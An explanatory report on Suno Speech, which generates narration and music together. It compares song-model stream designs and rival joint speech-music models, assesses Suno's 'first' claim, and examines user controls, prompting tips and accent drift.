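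How the developers trained the single stream mattered more than whether they split it into separate streams. Listeners rated the vocals from parallel streams slightly worse than those from the basic mixed mode, and the harmony was clearly worse. Alternating streams gave the clearest words, but Mixed Pro came within about one percentage point and had better harmony.

With alternating streams, putting the voice before the music in each frame raised the phoneme error rate from 39.46% to 41.82%. When the music comes first, the model can take that frame's music into account as it predicts the voice.

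*YuE* (2025) examines an earlier step, the loss of words when a codec compresses a song. Its developers transcribed 1,000 tracks before and after compression and compared the WER. The damage depended on how loud the voice was relative to the instruments, which they measured as

VAR = 10 log₁₀(Σv² / Σm²).

At −8 dB, where the accompaniment has about six times the energy of the voice, compressing the mix added more than 20 percentage points to the word error rate, compared with less than 10 for compressing the isolated voice. Metal lost the most words, followed by pop and hip-hop.

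YuE therefore uses two streams, with a voice token followed by an accompaniment token for each frame. In a test with two small models, the two-stream version reached a training loss about 0.4 lower than the mixed one. This is weaker evidence than the transcription test because the two models were predicting different tokens, and a separated voice may be easier to predict.

Using two streams also doubles the number of audio tokens per second, so problems with following the lyrics can start earlier in a song. When all the lyrics were placed before the audio, *YuE* followed them less reliably after about 3,000 audio tokens and failed completely beyond 6,000. Its first stage uses one token per frame for each stream, and its codec, which SongGen also uses, has 50 frames a second. Two streams therefore reach 3,000 tokens after 30 seconds, while a single stream would take a minute. YuE's developers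 solved the problem by dividing songs into sections and placing each section's lyrics next to its audio.

### A mixed plan with separate detail

LeVo uses both kinds of token. A large language model first predicts mixed tokens, which set the melody, rhythm and tempo for the whole song. A smaller network then uses the larger model's internal states to predict voice and accompaniment tokens in parallel. It runs slightly behind the larger model so that it can take the next few mixed tokens into account. At 25 frames a second, a two-minute song needs only 3,000 tokens in each of the three streams.

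Lei, Xu and colleagues also tested whether separate tokens help at the same bitrate. At 700 bits a second, songs rebuilt from separate tokens had a WER of 31.54%, compared with 33.43% for mixed tokens and 10.92% for the original recordings. Separate tokens also scored higher on a measure of overall sound quality, but similarity to the original singer was identical. Doubling the bitrate of the mixed tokens to 1,400 bits a second reduced their WER to 28.92%, lower than that of separate tokens at 700 bits a second.

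The separate tokens had a larger effect on the complete system. Without them, LeVo's phoneme error rate rose from 7.2% to 11.0%, and its score from ten music professionals for following the lyrics fell from 3.38 to 3.18 out of 5. The score for harmony between voice and instruments barely changed, from 3.90 to 3.84, which is consistent with the mixed plan being responsible for the harmony.

LeVo 2 uses the same design with about twice as many parameters and trains on 500,000 hours of songs, up from about 110,000. Twenty music professionals rated each system's songs from 1 to 10. Adding the separate tokens as a last stage of training modestly improved a model that was already good. Vocal sound quality rose from 6.32 to 6.53 and accompaniment quality from 6.91 to 7.10, while the phoneme error rate fell from 9.22% to 8.55%.

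In another comparison, *LeVo 2* reports an error rate of 22.41% for a version without the network that predicts separate tokens. The model also lacked that network just before the last stage, when its error rate was only 9.22%, so the 22.41% probably comes from a version in which a single network predicts all three kinds of token. If so, the higher error rate is due to the tokens interfering with one another in that network, rather than to the use of a mixed stream.

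*SketchSong* (2026) also begins with mixed tokens, then predicts four streams, for vocals, bass, drums and everything else. Song researchers have not settled on either a single stream or fully separate ones. Recent systems in this line plan the mix first, then add detail to the parts.

### From singing to narration

These results need some adjustment before they can be applied to Speech. A singer has to match the key and the beat, so a song suffers badly when voice and music don't respond to each other. A narrator has no tune to keep, and many pleasant piano pieces would suit the owl story whether or not they responded to its words. Coordinating voice and music through joint generation is therefore probably less useful for narration than for songs.

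The loudness of the voice relative to the music also differs. In the mix from the previous section, the piano was 18 dB below the narrator, so the voice had about 63 times as much energy. YuE's worst losses occurred when the accompaniment was much louder than the voice. A mixed stream should therefore preserve narration over soft piano far better than the words of a metal song, though Suno's "hype speeches over stadium drums" would be harder.

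Listeners tolerate a blurred word in a chorus, but narration needs more accuracy because a blurred name can spoil a story. LeVo 2 had a phoneme error rate of 8.55% on singing, the lowest of the open models in its comparison, while the TTS model of Xiang and colleagues had a word error rate of 1.54% on ordinary speech. One rate counts phonemes and the other counts words, and recognisers make more mistakes on singing, so the true gap is smaller than it looks. No published test measures how much of the gap remains when a joint model speaks over quiet music.

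### Mikey Shulman's account of Suno's song models

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* notes that Suno demonstrated full songs without publishing a technical report. The fullest public account from inside the company is Sequoia Capital's podcast interview with Shulman, *Suno's Mikey Shulman*. The interview is undated, but it predates Speech because Shulman refers to v5.5 as finished and v6 as planned.

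Shulman says that language models write the lyrics and expand a short request into a fuller set of style cues. Suno's own model then turns both into sound. He says Suno's models "don't know that there's vocals and instruments", because the company decided early on that built-in musical knowledge would limit them. For example, a model restricted to the twelve notes of Western music could not produce the pitches between them. The company models "everything as sound", starting from a wave with 48,000 samples a second.

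Taken literally, Shulman's statement describes a mixed signal with no labelled voice stream. It would also rule out a training aid like SongGen's extra vocal task. But he was speaking to a general audience about songs and may have simplified.

Shulman also credits an early breakthrough in compressing audio "really, really efficiently". Some compression is necessary because two minutes of audio at 48,000 samples a second is 5.76 million numbers, too many to predict one at a time at a reasonable speed. He doesn't specify whether the compressed audio consists of tokens or continuous numbers like those in LeVo's grid.

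He is more definite about the choice of method. Suno used autoregression instead of diffusion because it wanted complete songs that tell a story, even though competitors' short clips sounded crisper at the time. This doesn't rule out a final diffusion stage like LeVo's, which would improve the sound without changing how the model plans a song.

Outside tests fit the idea that Suno generates voice and music in one mixed signal, but they don't prove it. When Lei, Zhang and colleagues tested nine systems in May 2026, Suno v5 had the highest scores for vocal sound quality (6.77) and overall musicality (5.72). Its phoneme error rate was 12.40%, well above LeVo 2's. A mixed signal might produce attractive singing with less exact words, but so might training on listeners' preferences, which Shulman says Suno relies on heavily. In the LeVo 2 experiments, training for musicality alone improved the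 musical scores but raised the phoneme error rate from 10.59% to 11.41%.

Suno's editing tools give mixed evidence about whether its models generate voice and music together or as separate stems. Suno would have less need for its stem-separation tool if its models generated stems, though it would still need the tool for recordings that users upload. But Suno Studio, its music editor, can generate vocals, drums or synthesisers that Suno promises will "flow with your audio". This is accompaniment generation, so the company has working experience with more than one design.

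### Designs that fit Suno's description of Speech

The simplest reading of Suno's announcement is that Speech generates voice and music as a single mixed stream. This also matches Shulman's account of the song models and the structure of Bark. It is the most likely design if Speech descends from v6 and v6 works like its predecessors.

Paired streams fit the announcement just as well. So does LeVo's arrangement, if Suno counts a planner, a second network and a decoder as one model. Companies often use "model" that loosely. A diffusion model that generates the whole mix would also fit, although Suno would have had to depart from the method it chose for songs. It might have had a reason to do so, since many spoken pieces are shorter than a song.

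Accompaniment generation fits the announcement less well, because a system that finishes the voice and then generates music for it doesn't create the two together, even if both stages run inside one product. Generating the voice and music independently would contradict the announcement outright.

Listening to the output can't show whether Speech generates voice and music together or adds music to a finished reading. If the piano pauses just as the owl says "Hush", a joint model may have generated both at once, or an accompaniment model may have fitted the pause to the recorded voice. A user could keep the script and voice description fixed, change only the music description, and make many recordings of each version. If the narrator consistently read more slowly over a lullaby than over drums, that would rule out a voice model that ignores the music description. But an accompaniment system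 could produce the same result if its voice model also received that description.

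## Earlier and rival models that generate speech and music together

Suno claims that Speech is the first audio model to generate voice and music together. Song generators, including Suno's own, have put vocals over instruments for years, so the claim can only be true if "voice" means a speaking voice. Brody doesn't define the word, name any earlier model, or explain how Suno established that Speech was first. The only caution in the announcement is about faults in the beta.

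Suno's earlier model Bark could generate speech and music in one signal in 2023, and some users got Suno's V5 to produce spoken words over a backing track. Those results were unreliable, so it is fairer to compare Suno Speech with models whose developers documented the combination. The important points of comparison are whether each model generates the music in the same pass as the speech, whether users can request the music, and what the developers measured.

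### VoiceLDM: a script and a scene

The idea of giving one model a script and a separate description of everything else is at least three years old. In *VoiceLDM*, Lee, Yeon and colleagues (2023) describe a diffusion model that takes one prompt for the words and another for the surroundings, and generates ten seconds of audio containing both. They trained it on 2.4 million speech clips, many from noisy real-world recordings, and used a speech recogniser to produce most of the transcripts. They also mixed other sounds into some of the cleaner recordings, keeping the voice 4 to 20 dB louder than the added sounds.

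At each step of noise removal, the network makes one prediction with both prompts, one with each prompt alone and one with neither. If d is the description, c the script and ∅ an empty prompt, the model combines the predictions as

ε̃ = ε(d, c) + w_d[ε(d, ∅) − ε(∅, ∅)] + w_c[ε(∅, c) − ε(∅, ∅)].

Each bracket is the difference that one prompt makes by itself, and the weights w_d and w_c amplify it. With a weight of 5 on the description and 9 on the script, the WER was 12.41%. Reversing the weights made the audio match the description better but raised the WER to 18.46%.

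At equal weights of 7, VoiceLDM's WER was 13.05%, compared with 21.21% for the real recordings the test was based on. The real clips were noisy and their reference transcripts came from a second speech recogniser, so the lower WER doesn't mean that VoiceLDM spoke better than people do. On short sentences of clean speech, its WER was 3.91%.

A VoiceLDM user could put music in the description, and the model would generate it in the same pass as the voice. That makes VoiceLDM a strong precedent for the design. It is a weak precedent for narration with a score, because Lee and colleagues mention sound effects, singing and whispering as examples and never test speech over music separately.

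### Background music that nobody requested

Two models from 2025 produced music under speech but had no control for it. Microsoft's VibeVoice, a podcast model, can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among as many as four speakers, according to the *VibeVoice Technical Report*. Its documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, describes background music as "spontaneous" and says the developers can't directly control whether it appears.

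The developers had noticed that music was more likely if the voice sample had music in it. It could also turn up after a clean sample if the script contained phrases such as "Welcome to" or "Hello", presumably because the model had learned that programmes often open with a theme. The developers had left the noise in their training recordings because they liked the effect, which they call "a little easter egg".

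The same document also warns that VibeVoice "focuses solely on speech synthesis" and doesn't handle music. The Decoder's *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model* pointed out that this doesn't match the demos, some of which have background music. The warning and the demos are consistent if the warning describes the model's intended use. VibeVoice shows that a speech model can pick up music from uncleaned recordings, but users can't reliably get a particular kind, such as soft piano.

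Higgs Audio v2, from Boson AI, is a closer case. Its model card, now titled *Higgs TTS 2*, lists "simultaneous generation of speech and background music" among abilities rarely seen in earlier systems. Boson AI trained the model on more than 10 million hours of audio. The model uses a single tokenizer for speech, music and other sounds, and its weights are open.

The model accepts a description of the scene, so a user could try asking for music there. But the model card's examples describe only a quiet room, and Boson AI describes the model's unusual abilities as emergent, meaning they appeared without specific training. The published tests measure speech, emotion and dialogue, but not the music or how well listeners can follow the words over it.

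### Models with a music instruction

By 2026, users could specify the music. *Ming-Omni-TTS*, a page from inclusionAI, a research group at the Chinese company Ant Group, has ten demonstrations of a sentence spoken over music in a single channel. Each instruction gives a genre, a mood, an instrument, a theme and the level of the speech relative to the music. One specifies disco with a drum kit and a birthday theme, and the voice invites everyone to celebrate to the beat.

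In all ten, the speech is 5 dB above the music, so the voice has about three times the music's energy. The piano in the owl story was 18 dB below the voice, so the music here is louder than most narration would have. The model generates speech and music in the same pass, in groups of tokens, at about 3.1 steps per second of audio, or about 75 steps for a 24-second reading.

inclusionAI calls this the "industry's first autoregressive model" to generate speech, ambient sound and music jointly in one channel. Its page is undated, though it compares the model with Qwen3-TTS, whose report came out in 2026. *Ming-Flash-Omni* (2025), a paper on a larger model from the same family, describes the same ability. That paper also cites work from 2026, so the passage may belong to a later revision and can't safely push the date back to 2025. As for accuracy, *Ming-Omni TTS*, a page on the speech service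 TTS.ai, gives the smallest version a WER of 0.83% on Chinese tests. inclusionAI's page has no figure for speech with music.

*Dasheng AudioGen* (Mei, Dinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a diffusion-type model from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Xiaomi that generates a whole mix of speech, music and sound effects at once. Each prompt has up to six fields: the overall scene, the speaker's style, the transcript, the music, the sound effects and the acoustic environment. The researchers trained the model on 77,000 hours of audio and compared it with a pipeline that used Qwen3-TTS for the voice, MusicGen for the music and a third model for the effects.

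| Clips tested | WER, one joint model | WER, separate models mixed | WER, Qwen3-TTS voice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech only | 22.96% | 13.14% | – |
| Speech with music | 21.96% | 24.31% | 15.60% |
| Speech, music and effects | 28.98% | 62.14% | 14.92% |

The pipeline's voice started out much clearer than the joint model's but lost clarity in the mix, while adding music did not visibly harm the joint model's voice. The clips differ from row to row, so small changes between rows mean little. Mei and colleagues attribute the pipeline's losses to music and effects masking the voice. Ducking addresses this problem, so a producer who set the levels carefully should do better than this pipeline did.

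They also asked 20 audio professionals to rate overall quality, including how well the parts of a mix fit together. The professionals rated the joint model above the pipeline in every category that contained speech, and in those categories its scores didn't differ significantly from those of real recordings. With only 20 raters and a small sample of clips, the test could have missed a modest difference. Still, it is direct evidence that a model published in May 2026 produced a "cohesive" result.

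Every clip from *Dasheng AudioGen* lasts ten seconds. By August, some of its developers had relaxed this limit in *MiDashengLM-Gen* (Sun, Dinkel and colleagues, 2026). *MiDashengLM-Gen* keeps the separate fields, but a language model works through the recording in slices of a fifth of a second, and a second network generates the sound of each slice. The model determines when each clip ends, at any length from 1 to 20 seconds. On a standard English speech test, its word error rate (WER) was 2.79%, compared with 12.15% for *Dasheng AudioGen* and 1.24% for Qwen3-TTS.

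Sun and colleagues released the code and trained weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could generate speech over requested music from one model about two months before Speech came out. The 30-second owl story would be too long for that model. They report WER only for speech by itself, though WER for speech over music would be the most useful measurement here.

### Seed Audio 1.0

ByteDance's Seed Audio 1.0 is the most serious challenge to Suno's claim because it is a commercial service, makes recordings long enough for narration, and came out first. Segmind's *Seed Audio 1.0*, a post by a company that sells access to AI models, gives the release date as 23 June 2026. ByteDance's *From Speech to Audio Creation* (2026), dated 20 July, announces that the model is available through BytePlus, the company's business platform. Both dates are before Suno began its month of private testing.

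According to ByteDance, a language model turns the prompt into instructions for the scene, and a diffusion model generates the finished audio. One pass can produce two minutes of audio, which the user can extend. The user can describe a voice or supply a sample of one, and can set the start of each line of dialogue to within a tenth of a second.

ByteDance says little about music, however. It lists speech, sound effects, ambience and "other scene-level audio elements" as the output, and mentions music only when it promises to extend precise timing control to it later. This suggests that the model already generates music but users can't yet control its timing precisely. Companies that resell the model say explicitly that it generates music. Morphic's *Seed Audio 1.0* promises voice, instrumental music and effects "together from a single text prompt", and Pika's *Seed Audio 1.0* describes the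 same combination "in one pass". Resellers have a reason to praise the model, but the writer at Segmind had tested it and called it the first model they had tried that handled all of these together.

ByteDance reports that more than 90% of the audio was usable in most of the scenarios it tested, and that listeners rated naturalness above 4 in most languages. It doesn't report a word error rate. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-Gen-Preview Technical Report* (Dai, Duan and colleagues, 2026), from its competitor Alibaba, gives a rate of 1.20% for ByteDance's model on English dialogues, using a test built at Alibaba. The report doesn't mention music in that test.

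They also tested about a hundred scenes in which the prompt listed several sounds with start and end times. An AI judge detected 98.8% of the requested sounds in Seed Audio's output and 88.6% in that of Alibaba's own model. But Seed Audio timed the sounds less accurately, with the requested and actual intervals overlapping by 38.5% on average, compared with 43.7% for Alibaba's model. This fits ByteDance's admission that Seed Audio's timing control is mainly for dialogue.

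Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-Gen-Preview is a rival model from July 2026. A language model first converts the request into a timeline, then a single diffusion model generates the complete mix in stereo. Dai and colleagues use the term "long-range structured audio", by which they evidently mean music, because they cite MusicGen as an example and score the results for melody and arrangement. On those scores, the model came close to a dedicated song generator from the same company, though the sample was small and the two systems had different training data.

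### Dates, inputs and reported accuracy

The error rates below come from different tests run by developers or other testers, and all but two are for speech without deliberate background sound. They can't be used to rank the models.

| Model | Developer and date | Access | Inputs | Can the user ask for music? | Reported speech errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceLDM | KAIST, September 2023 | Open code | Script; scene description or sample | Yes, but untested | 13.05% WER in noisy scenes |
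| Higgs Audio v2 | Boson AI, 2025 | Open weights | Script, scene description, voice sample | No documented control | 2.44% WER, Seed-TTS Eval |
| VibeVoice-1.5B | Microsoft, 2025 | Open weights, code withdrawn after misuse | Script, voice samples | No | 3.04% WER, Seed-TTS Eval (English) |
| Ming-omni-tts | Ant Group, 2026 | Open weights | Script, voice sample, music fields | Yes, including its level | 0.83% WER, Chinese |
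| Dasheng AudioGen | Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Xiaomi, May 2026 | Paper and demos | Prompt in up to six fields | Yes | 21.96% WER, speech with music |
| Seed Audio 1.0 | ByteDance, June 2026 | Closed, sold as a service | Prompt, up to three voice samples | Yes, without exact timing | 1.20% WER, Alibaba's dialogue test |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-Gen-Preview | Alibaba, July 2026 | Technical report | Prompt, voice samples | Yes | 1.61% WER, Seed-TTS Eval (English) |
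| MiDashengLM-Gen | Xiaomi, August 2026 | Open code and weights | Prompt in up to six fields | Yes | 2.79% WER, Seed-TTS Eval (English) |
| Speech | Suno, October 2026 | Closed, inside Suno | Idea or script, voice and music descriptions | Yes | None published |

### Which version of the claim survives

Suno Speech was not the first model in research to generate speech and music together. *Dasheng AudioGen* generated intelligible speech and requested music in one pass in May 2026, with a published test of the combination, and its developers credit an earlier model, BagPiper, with generating mixed audio. If VoiceLDM's untested ability counts, the date goes back to 2023. Suno hasn't made Speech open, so it can't be the first open model either.

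IT之家 describes Suno Speech more narrowly as the first closed-source end-to-end model to generate a reading and its music in one go, but Seed Audio is also closed-source. Seed Audio is arguably not end-to-end, because a language model prepares the instructions for a separate sound generator, but Suno hasn't disclosed whether Speech is divided in a similar way.

Brody claimed a first without conditions, but other developers in this field qualify their claims. Mei and colleagues claim only the first non-autoregressive model designed and evaluated for mixed scenes with intelligible speech, and inclusionAI claims the first autoregressive one. Even that narrower claim may be wrong, because BagPiper is also autoregressive.

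The claim is more defensible if it is limited to consumer products. ByteDance launched Seed Audio on a platform for businesses, and most of the other models were released as research papers or as weights that need some technical skill to run. Suno put Speech in an app that was already popular with the general public. Morphic does sell Seed Audio to individuals through a website, with a free plan, but its page is undated, so it's unclear whether Morphic started before October.

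Video generators complicate this version of the claim, although Suno can fairly reply that it was only about audio models. ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 generates dialogue, sound effects and background music along with the picture. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that the music follows the rhythm of the video. ByteDance has added the model to its video editor CapCut, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, so a CapCut user could make a narrated clip with music and ignore the picture.

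Speech may still be the first mass-market audio product built specifically to combine a spoken voice with original music. Seed Audio treats music as one layer of a scene, alongside footsteps and rain, and inclusionAI's demonstrations are single sentences. Suno made songs before it turned to speech, and musical style is one of the two things users describe in Speech. This difference in emphasis would explain why the company felt justified in using the word "first".

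It is unclear whether Speech was the first to give narration a full score, meaning music that develops over the length of a story instead of looping underneath it. Seed Audio can run for two minutes, long enough to fit the owl story four times, and Morphic advertises it for audiobooks and for adding narration and a score to video. Nobody has published a comparison of the music the two services generate under speech, and Brody doesn't give a maximum length for a Speech recording.

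## How users direct the voice, accent and music

Users direct Speech by describing what they want in ordinary words. Most TTS tools also have menus, sliders and marks that users can place in the script. Some of those controls produce exactly what the user requests, whereas a description only makes the desired result more likely.

### What a Speech user can specify

Suno's release note links to a tutorial for step-by-step instructions, and the company's help centre has an article called *What is Suno Speech (beta)?* *Suno Guide* cites that article but sums up Speech in a single sentence. Brody mentions descriptions of the voice and the music but doesn't list the form's fields, so it is unclear whether the two descriptions go in separate boxes.

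Europa Press, citing Suno's announcement, reported that the user chooses the voice, the style and "incluso el acento" (even the accent). The announcement mentions accents only in Brody's joke about British accents wandering. The joke implies that users can ask for a British accent, but it isn't evidence of an accent menu. Users probably include the accent in their description of the voice, along with the speaker's age, pace and mood.

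Brody says Speech is "built right into Suno", so its form may resemble the one for songs, which has two modes. Simple mode has one box for a prompt. Suno's *Make a song in Simple Mode* gives the example "A synth pop song about having fun all night", and users can instead click a pair of dice for a random prompt. Suno then writes the lyrics and chooses everything the user left out.

The more detailed mode has separate boxes for the lyrics, the style and the title. *Suno Guide* calls it Custom Mode, and it is apparently the same as the Advanced Mode in one of Suno's videos about v6. The style box takes descriptions of the instruments and the singer together, such as "indie folk rock, acoustic guitar, warm female vocals". Users can also choose a male or female voice, and a field called Exclude lets them list anything they don't want to hear.

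Even in the detailed mode, the model may not receive the style description as the user wrote it. The v6 song form has a Variety slider that rewrites the description to produce more varied results, and users have to set it to zero to keep their own wording. If Speech also rewrites descriptions, the model could receive a blander or more theatrical version of "a tired Glaswegian bus driver".

Neither Brody nor the release note lists the languages Speech supports. Suno's song models infer the language from the lyrics, and Speech could do the same with a script.

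It is also unclear whether Speech can use saved voices, which let users have Suno sing in their own voice. Suno offers the feature for songs, and neither the announcement nor the release note extends it to Speech. Suno's help page *Voices* explains that users upload or record between 15 seconds and 4 minutes of audio and choose the best two minutes. They then read a short phrase aloud, which Suno compares with the recording to check that the voice is theirs.

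### One poem entered three ways

The difference between the modes is easier to see with a poem short enough to enter whole:

> The kettle sings, the lamp burns low,
> the road has gone beneath the snow.
> Stay. Let the last bus go.

The three entries below are untested examples. They assume that Speech uses the same two layouts as Suno's song form.

In Simple mode, the user types one request, such as "An old woman reads this poem over quiet piano", and pastes the poem after it. The software has to work out which words are instructions and which are the script. It might read the instruction aloud, or treat the poem as a theme and write a new one, since Simple mode normally writes the lyrics for a song. Brody says people can enter "something you've written", which suggests that Speech keeps the user's text, but he doesn't promise that it does so word for word. This request also leaves the accent,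 the pace and the shape of the music to Speech.

In the detailed mode, the user enters the poem in its own box, so it is clear what the narrator should read. The user can then describe the voice as "woman in her seventies, soft Edinburgh accent, low and unhurried" and the music as "solo piano, sparse and slow, fading after the last line".

That makes eight requests. For songs, *Suno Guide* recommends four to seven because, in its author's experience with V5.5 and earlier models, requests in longer lists conflicted and the results were muddy. If Speech also uses one box for voice and music, this user might get better results by dropping "low" and the instruction about fading. "Slow" should stay attached to the piano, or it may affect the reading as well.

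The pause after "Stay" is better marked in the poem than in the description. The full stop already signals a pause, and a line break would signal it more strongly. The model determines how long the pause lasts.

Length is also hard to control. The 20-word poem takes about eight seconds to read at 150 words a minute, which leaves little room for music. Suno added a length slider for songs to its website in July 2026, but announced it for V5.5, which it has since retired. A Speech user can at least ask for a long piano introduction.

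For the third entry, the user keeps the poem and the description of the voice but wants no music. Neither Brody nor the release note mentions a switch for this. The song form has an Instrumental switch, but it removes the voice and keeps the music.

A user could write "voice only, no music" in the description. For songs, according to *Suno Guide*, such negative requests are unreliable in the style box and work better in the Exclude field. If Speech has an Exclude field, a user could try listing "music, piano, drums, strings" there.

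Suno also hasn't stated in the announcement or the release note whether the model behind Speech can produce a voice alone. A joint model could learn to do this if its training data included unaccompanied speech. But Suno could equally send voice-only requests to a different model, and users couldn't easily tell.

Users can also get the voice alone by generating the poem with music and then separating the two. Paying subscribers can extract the voice from a song with Suno's Split from Mix tool, at 10 credits per stem. This keeps the original reading, though some piano may remain. The release note on Speech doesn't mention stem separation.

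### Getting Suno's song models to speak

Before Suno Speech, users had trouble stopping the voice from singing. Whittaker attributes much of this to how they described the music. If the description asks for a big chord progression, a catchy melody or an energetic build, the model sings the words as part of a song.

Whittaker therefore recommends asking for very plain music, with words such as "minimal", "documentary", "underscore" or "ambient pulse". In the script, the user should replace labels like "chorus", which prompt a repeated melody, with a [NARRATION] label above each block of text. Short lines, full punctuation and cues such as [PAUSE] or [BEAT] make the text look less like lyrics. The user should also ask for speech in both the description and the text.

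The owl story might have begun like this:

> [NARRATION]
> Doctor Owl lived at twelve Elm Street.
> [PAUSE]
> Every night, at eight thirty, she read to the mice.

This explanation comes from one user's experience, not a controlled test, but it fits how these models work. A song model learns mostly from recordings in which words over a full arrangement are sung. When a user asks for spoken words over a soaring orchestra, the word "spoken" suggests speech, but the orchestra suggests a song. Plain music and text without verses remove some of the cues for a song.

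The method also rules out the most dramatic music. Someone who wanted a pep talk over stadium drums had to describe the sort of backing that made singing more likely. Suno Speech should help most with requests like this, if it keeps the voice speaking whatever the music is.

*Suno Guide* lists other bracketed tags that users put in lyrics, including [Spoken Word], [Whisper] and [Silence]. The list is based on V5.5 and earlier models, and Suno hasn't published guidance on how v6 treats these tags. In Speech, it would be sensible to try a tag on a short text first, in case the narrator reads it aloud.

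Respelling is a safer technique to carry over from songs to speech. The *Suno v5 Multilingual & English Pronunciation Guide* advises lyricists to start with the normal spelling of a name and switch to a phonetic one if the model gets it wrong. It suggests "A-I" where the letters should be pronounced separately, and "dee-jay" for DJ. A Speech user can likewise write "Neev" for the smallest mouse's name, because respelling needs no special feature, only a script that reaches the model unchanged.

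### Menus, sliders and marks in TTS tools

A TTS user normally chooses a voice from a list. An example request in Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* documentation specifies American English and a voice called "en-US-Chirp3-HD-Charon". Using that name again should produce the same narrator, unless Google changes or withdraws the voice. A description such as "woman in her seventies" fits many voices, so two episodes of a story made from the same description could have different narrators.

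Choosing an accent from a menu is more restrictive than describing one. Adobe's *supported languages in generate speech* lists eight languages and 12 accents for the speech model in Firefly, Adobe's set of generative tools. Spanish has three accents, but English has only American and Indian. For British or Australian English, the user has to switch to a model from ElevenLabs, which Adobe's *text to speech* lists among Firefly's partner models. Neither model's list of English accents includes Scottish or Irish. A Suno Speech user can type "Edinburgh" in the description, but may not get the accent.

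A menu guarantees which voice the software uses, and that voice usually, but not always, has the right accent. According to ElevenLabs' *Why does my voice change accent or language?*, the accent comes from the chosen voice, and a voice used outside its native language may keep its original accent or drift between several.

Speed controls are more exact when they take a number. Deepgram's *Aura-2 Voice Controls* describes a TTS service whose speaking rate developers can set anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5 times normal. If the setting scales the whole reading, including the pauses, the 24 seconds of the owl story become

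24 / 1.5 = 16 seconds at the fastest rate, and 24 / 0.7 ≈ 34 seconds at the slowest.

A producer can also change the speed of a finished voice recording with ordinary audio software. Doing this to a Speech recording would change the tempo of the piano too.

Pauses show the same difference. In Adobe's *Add pauses to the speech text*, the user places the cursor in the script, selects "Add pause" and sets its length. A tool can pass the pause to the model as an instruction, which the model may follow loosely, or insert silence of the exact length into the recording. At 24,000 samples a second, a two-second pause is 48,000 zeros. Inserting those zeros into a finished mix of voice and piano interrupts the piano as well as the voice.

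Other controls let users choose exactly where an instruction applies, but give them less exact control over its effect. Adobe's *Add tone to the speech text* shows a user highlighting the single word "unforgettable" and choosing a tone for it, but listeners may not hear the emotion the user intended. Adobe's *Fix pronunciation in the speech text* describes a similar method for names and technical terms, where the user highlights a word and adjusts how it sounds. Deepgram offers pronunciation controls in English and Spanish.

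Adobe's *Generate speech using partner models* lists sliders for stability, similarity to the selected voice and "style exaggeration", which sets how closely the reading follows a chosen style. Listeners can't measure these qualities the way they can measure speed with a stopwatch, so in practice users move a slider, listen, and move it again.

Many TTS tools also accept written directions, so the two kinds of interface overlap. Google's Gemini speech models combine a named voice with a plain-language instruction about style, accent and pace. Wondercraft, which makes software for producing podcasts and other audio, has a Convo Mode for dialogue with a box for delivery instructions. Its article *Why does my voice change accent or sound different across my production?* suggests entries such as "Speaker 1: speaks with a strong British accent". Wondercraft says only that this can help guide the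 AI, and recommends its Standard Mode instead for users who need to preserve a voice's regional accent.

### Exact requests and hopeful ones

The table below compares what users can rely on each kind of interface to do. The entries for Speech are inferences from the inputs Brody describes, and TTS tools vary in which controls they offer.

| Request | Speech | TTS tool |
|---|---|---|
| Read these exact words | Likely, but the model may misread or skip some | Likely, with the same risk |
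| Use last week's narrator | Describe the voice again and hope for a close match | Choose the same named voice |
| Use a British accent | Ask in the description | Choose a British voice, if there is one; the accent may still slip |
| Pause for two seconds | Suggest it with punctuation or a line break | Exact if the software inserts silence |
| Read 20% faster | Ask for a faster reading | Set a speed of 1.2, where the tool accepts numbers |
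| Say "Neev" for Niamh | Respell the name | Respell it, or use a pronunciation control |
| Play soft piano underneath | Ask in the description | Add the piano afterwards |
| Use no music | No documented switch in the announcement or release note | Normally automatic |

"Normally" is necessary in the last row because of exceptions such as VibeVoice, with its unrequested music.

Both Speech and TTS pipelines can misread words. A TTS user can regenerate a single sentence, but Brody describes no way to do this in Speech. For songs, v6 accepts plain-language edits such as "Change the lyric from 'love' to 'light.'" If Speech gains the same ability, its users could correct a misread name without losing a reading they like.

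Descriptions have an advantage when a user wants something no menu lists. A user can ask Speech for a weary lighthouse keeper reading over a funeral march without knowing which voice, speed and pitch would sound weary. The user can also describe how the voice and music should relate, for example by asking for the piano to stop when the narrator says "Stay". A TTS tool has no control for this because it generates only speech. The producer has to cut the music separately, which takes longer but puts the silence exactly where they want it.

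## Why accents drift and pauses run long

Brody admits that British accents in Speech "can wander off to Australia and back" and that dramatic pauses "may be *very* dramatic". The phrase "and back" suggests that the accent drifts within a single recording. He doesn't say what causes either fault or how often it occurs.

### Faults reported since the launch

As of late November 2026, Suno's release notes listed no fix for either fault and no new faults. IT之家 wrote that accents change midway and that pauses make the phrasing too slow, but it was paraphrasing Suno, not reporting a test.

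The Dutch music site Digimuziek did report one in *Suno Speech* (2026), published five days after the launch. The writer tried a Dutch text, called the outcome "een drama" (a disaster) and linked to the recording, but didn't explain what was wrong with it. The article ends with a leftover drafting note, apparently from an AI writing assistant, which says that its author hadn't tried Speech and recommends adding a Dutch example. The site's writer most likely followed that advice and forgot to delete the note. Even if the test was real, it is only one recording, in a language that Suno hasn't said Speech supports.

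Accent leakage, in which a voice carries the accent of one language into another, could spoil a Dutch reading. *Improving quality and robustness in LLM-based text-to-speech systems* (2026) lists it among the persistent problems of TTS models built on language models. If Suno trained Speech mostly on English, its narrators might read Dutch with English vowels.

### Possible causes of accent drift

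As far as Suno has disclosed, the accent in Speech comes from a few words of description, which may be too little to keep it steady. A voice sample contains the narrator's actual vowels, which a description like "British woman" doesn't specify.

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Controllability*, tested seven open TTS systems that can create a voice from a description alone. They requested six groups of English accents, generated 3,000 recordings per accent with each system, and used a classifier to identify the accent in each recording. When they requested North American English, the classifier identified it at least 74.4% of the time in every system. British English usually came second, and it trailed North American English in five of the seven systems. In at least four systems, requests for Oceanian English, the group that covers Australia, succeeded less often than the 16.7%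 expected from random guessing among six accents.

Descriptions are therefore an unreliable way to get most accents. The test measured whether the systems produced the requested accent, but it couldn't detect drift within a recording because the classifier gave each recording a single label. A reading that began in a London accent and ended in a Sydney one would have counted as one or the other.

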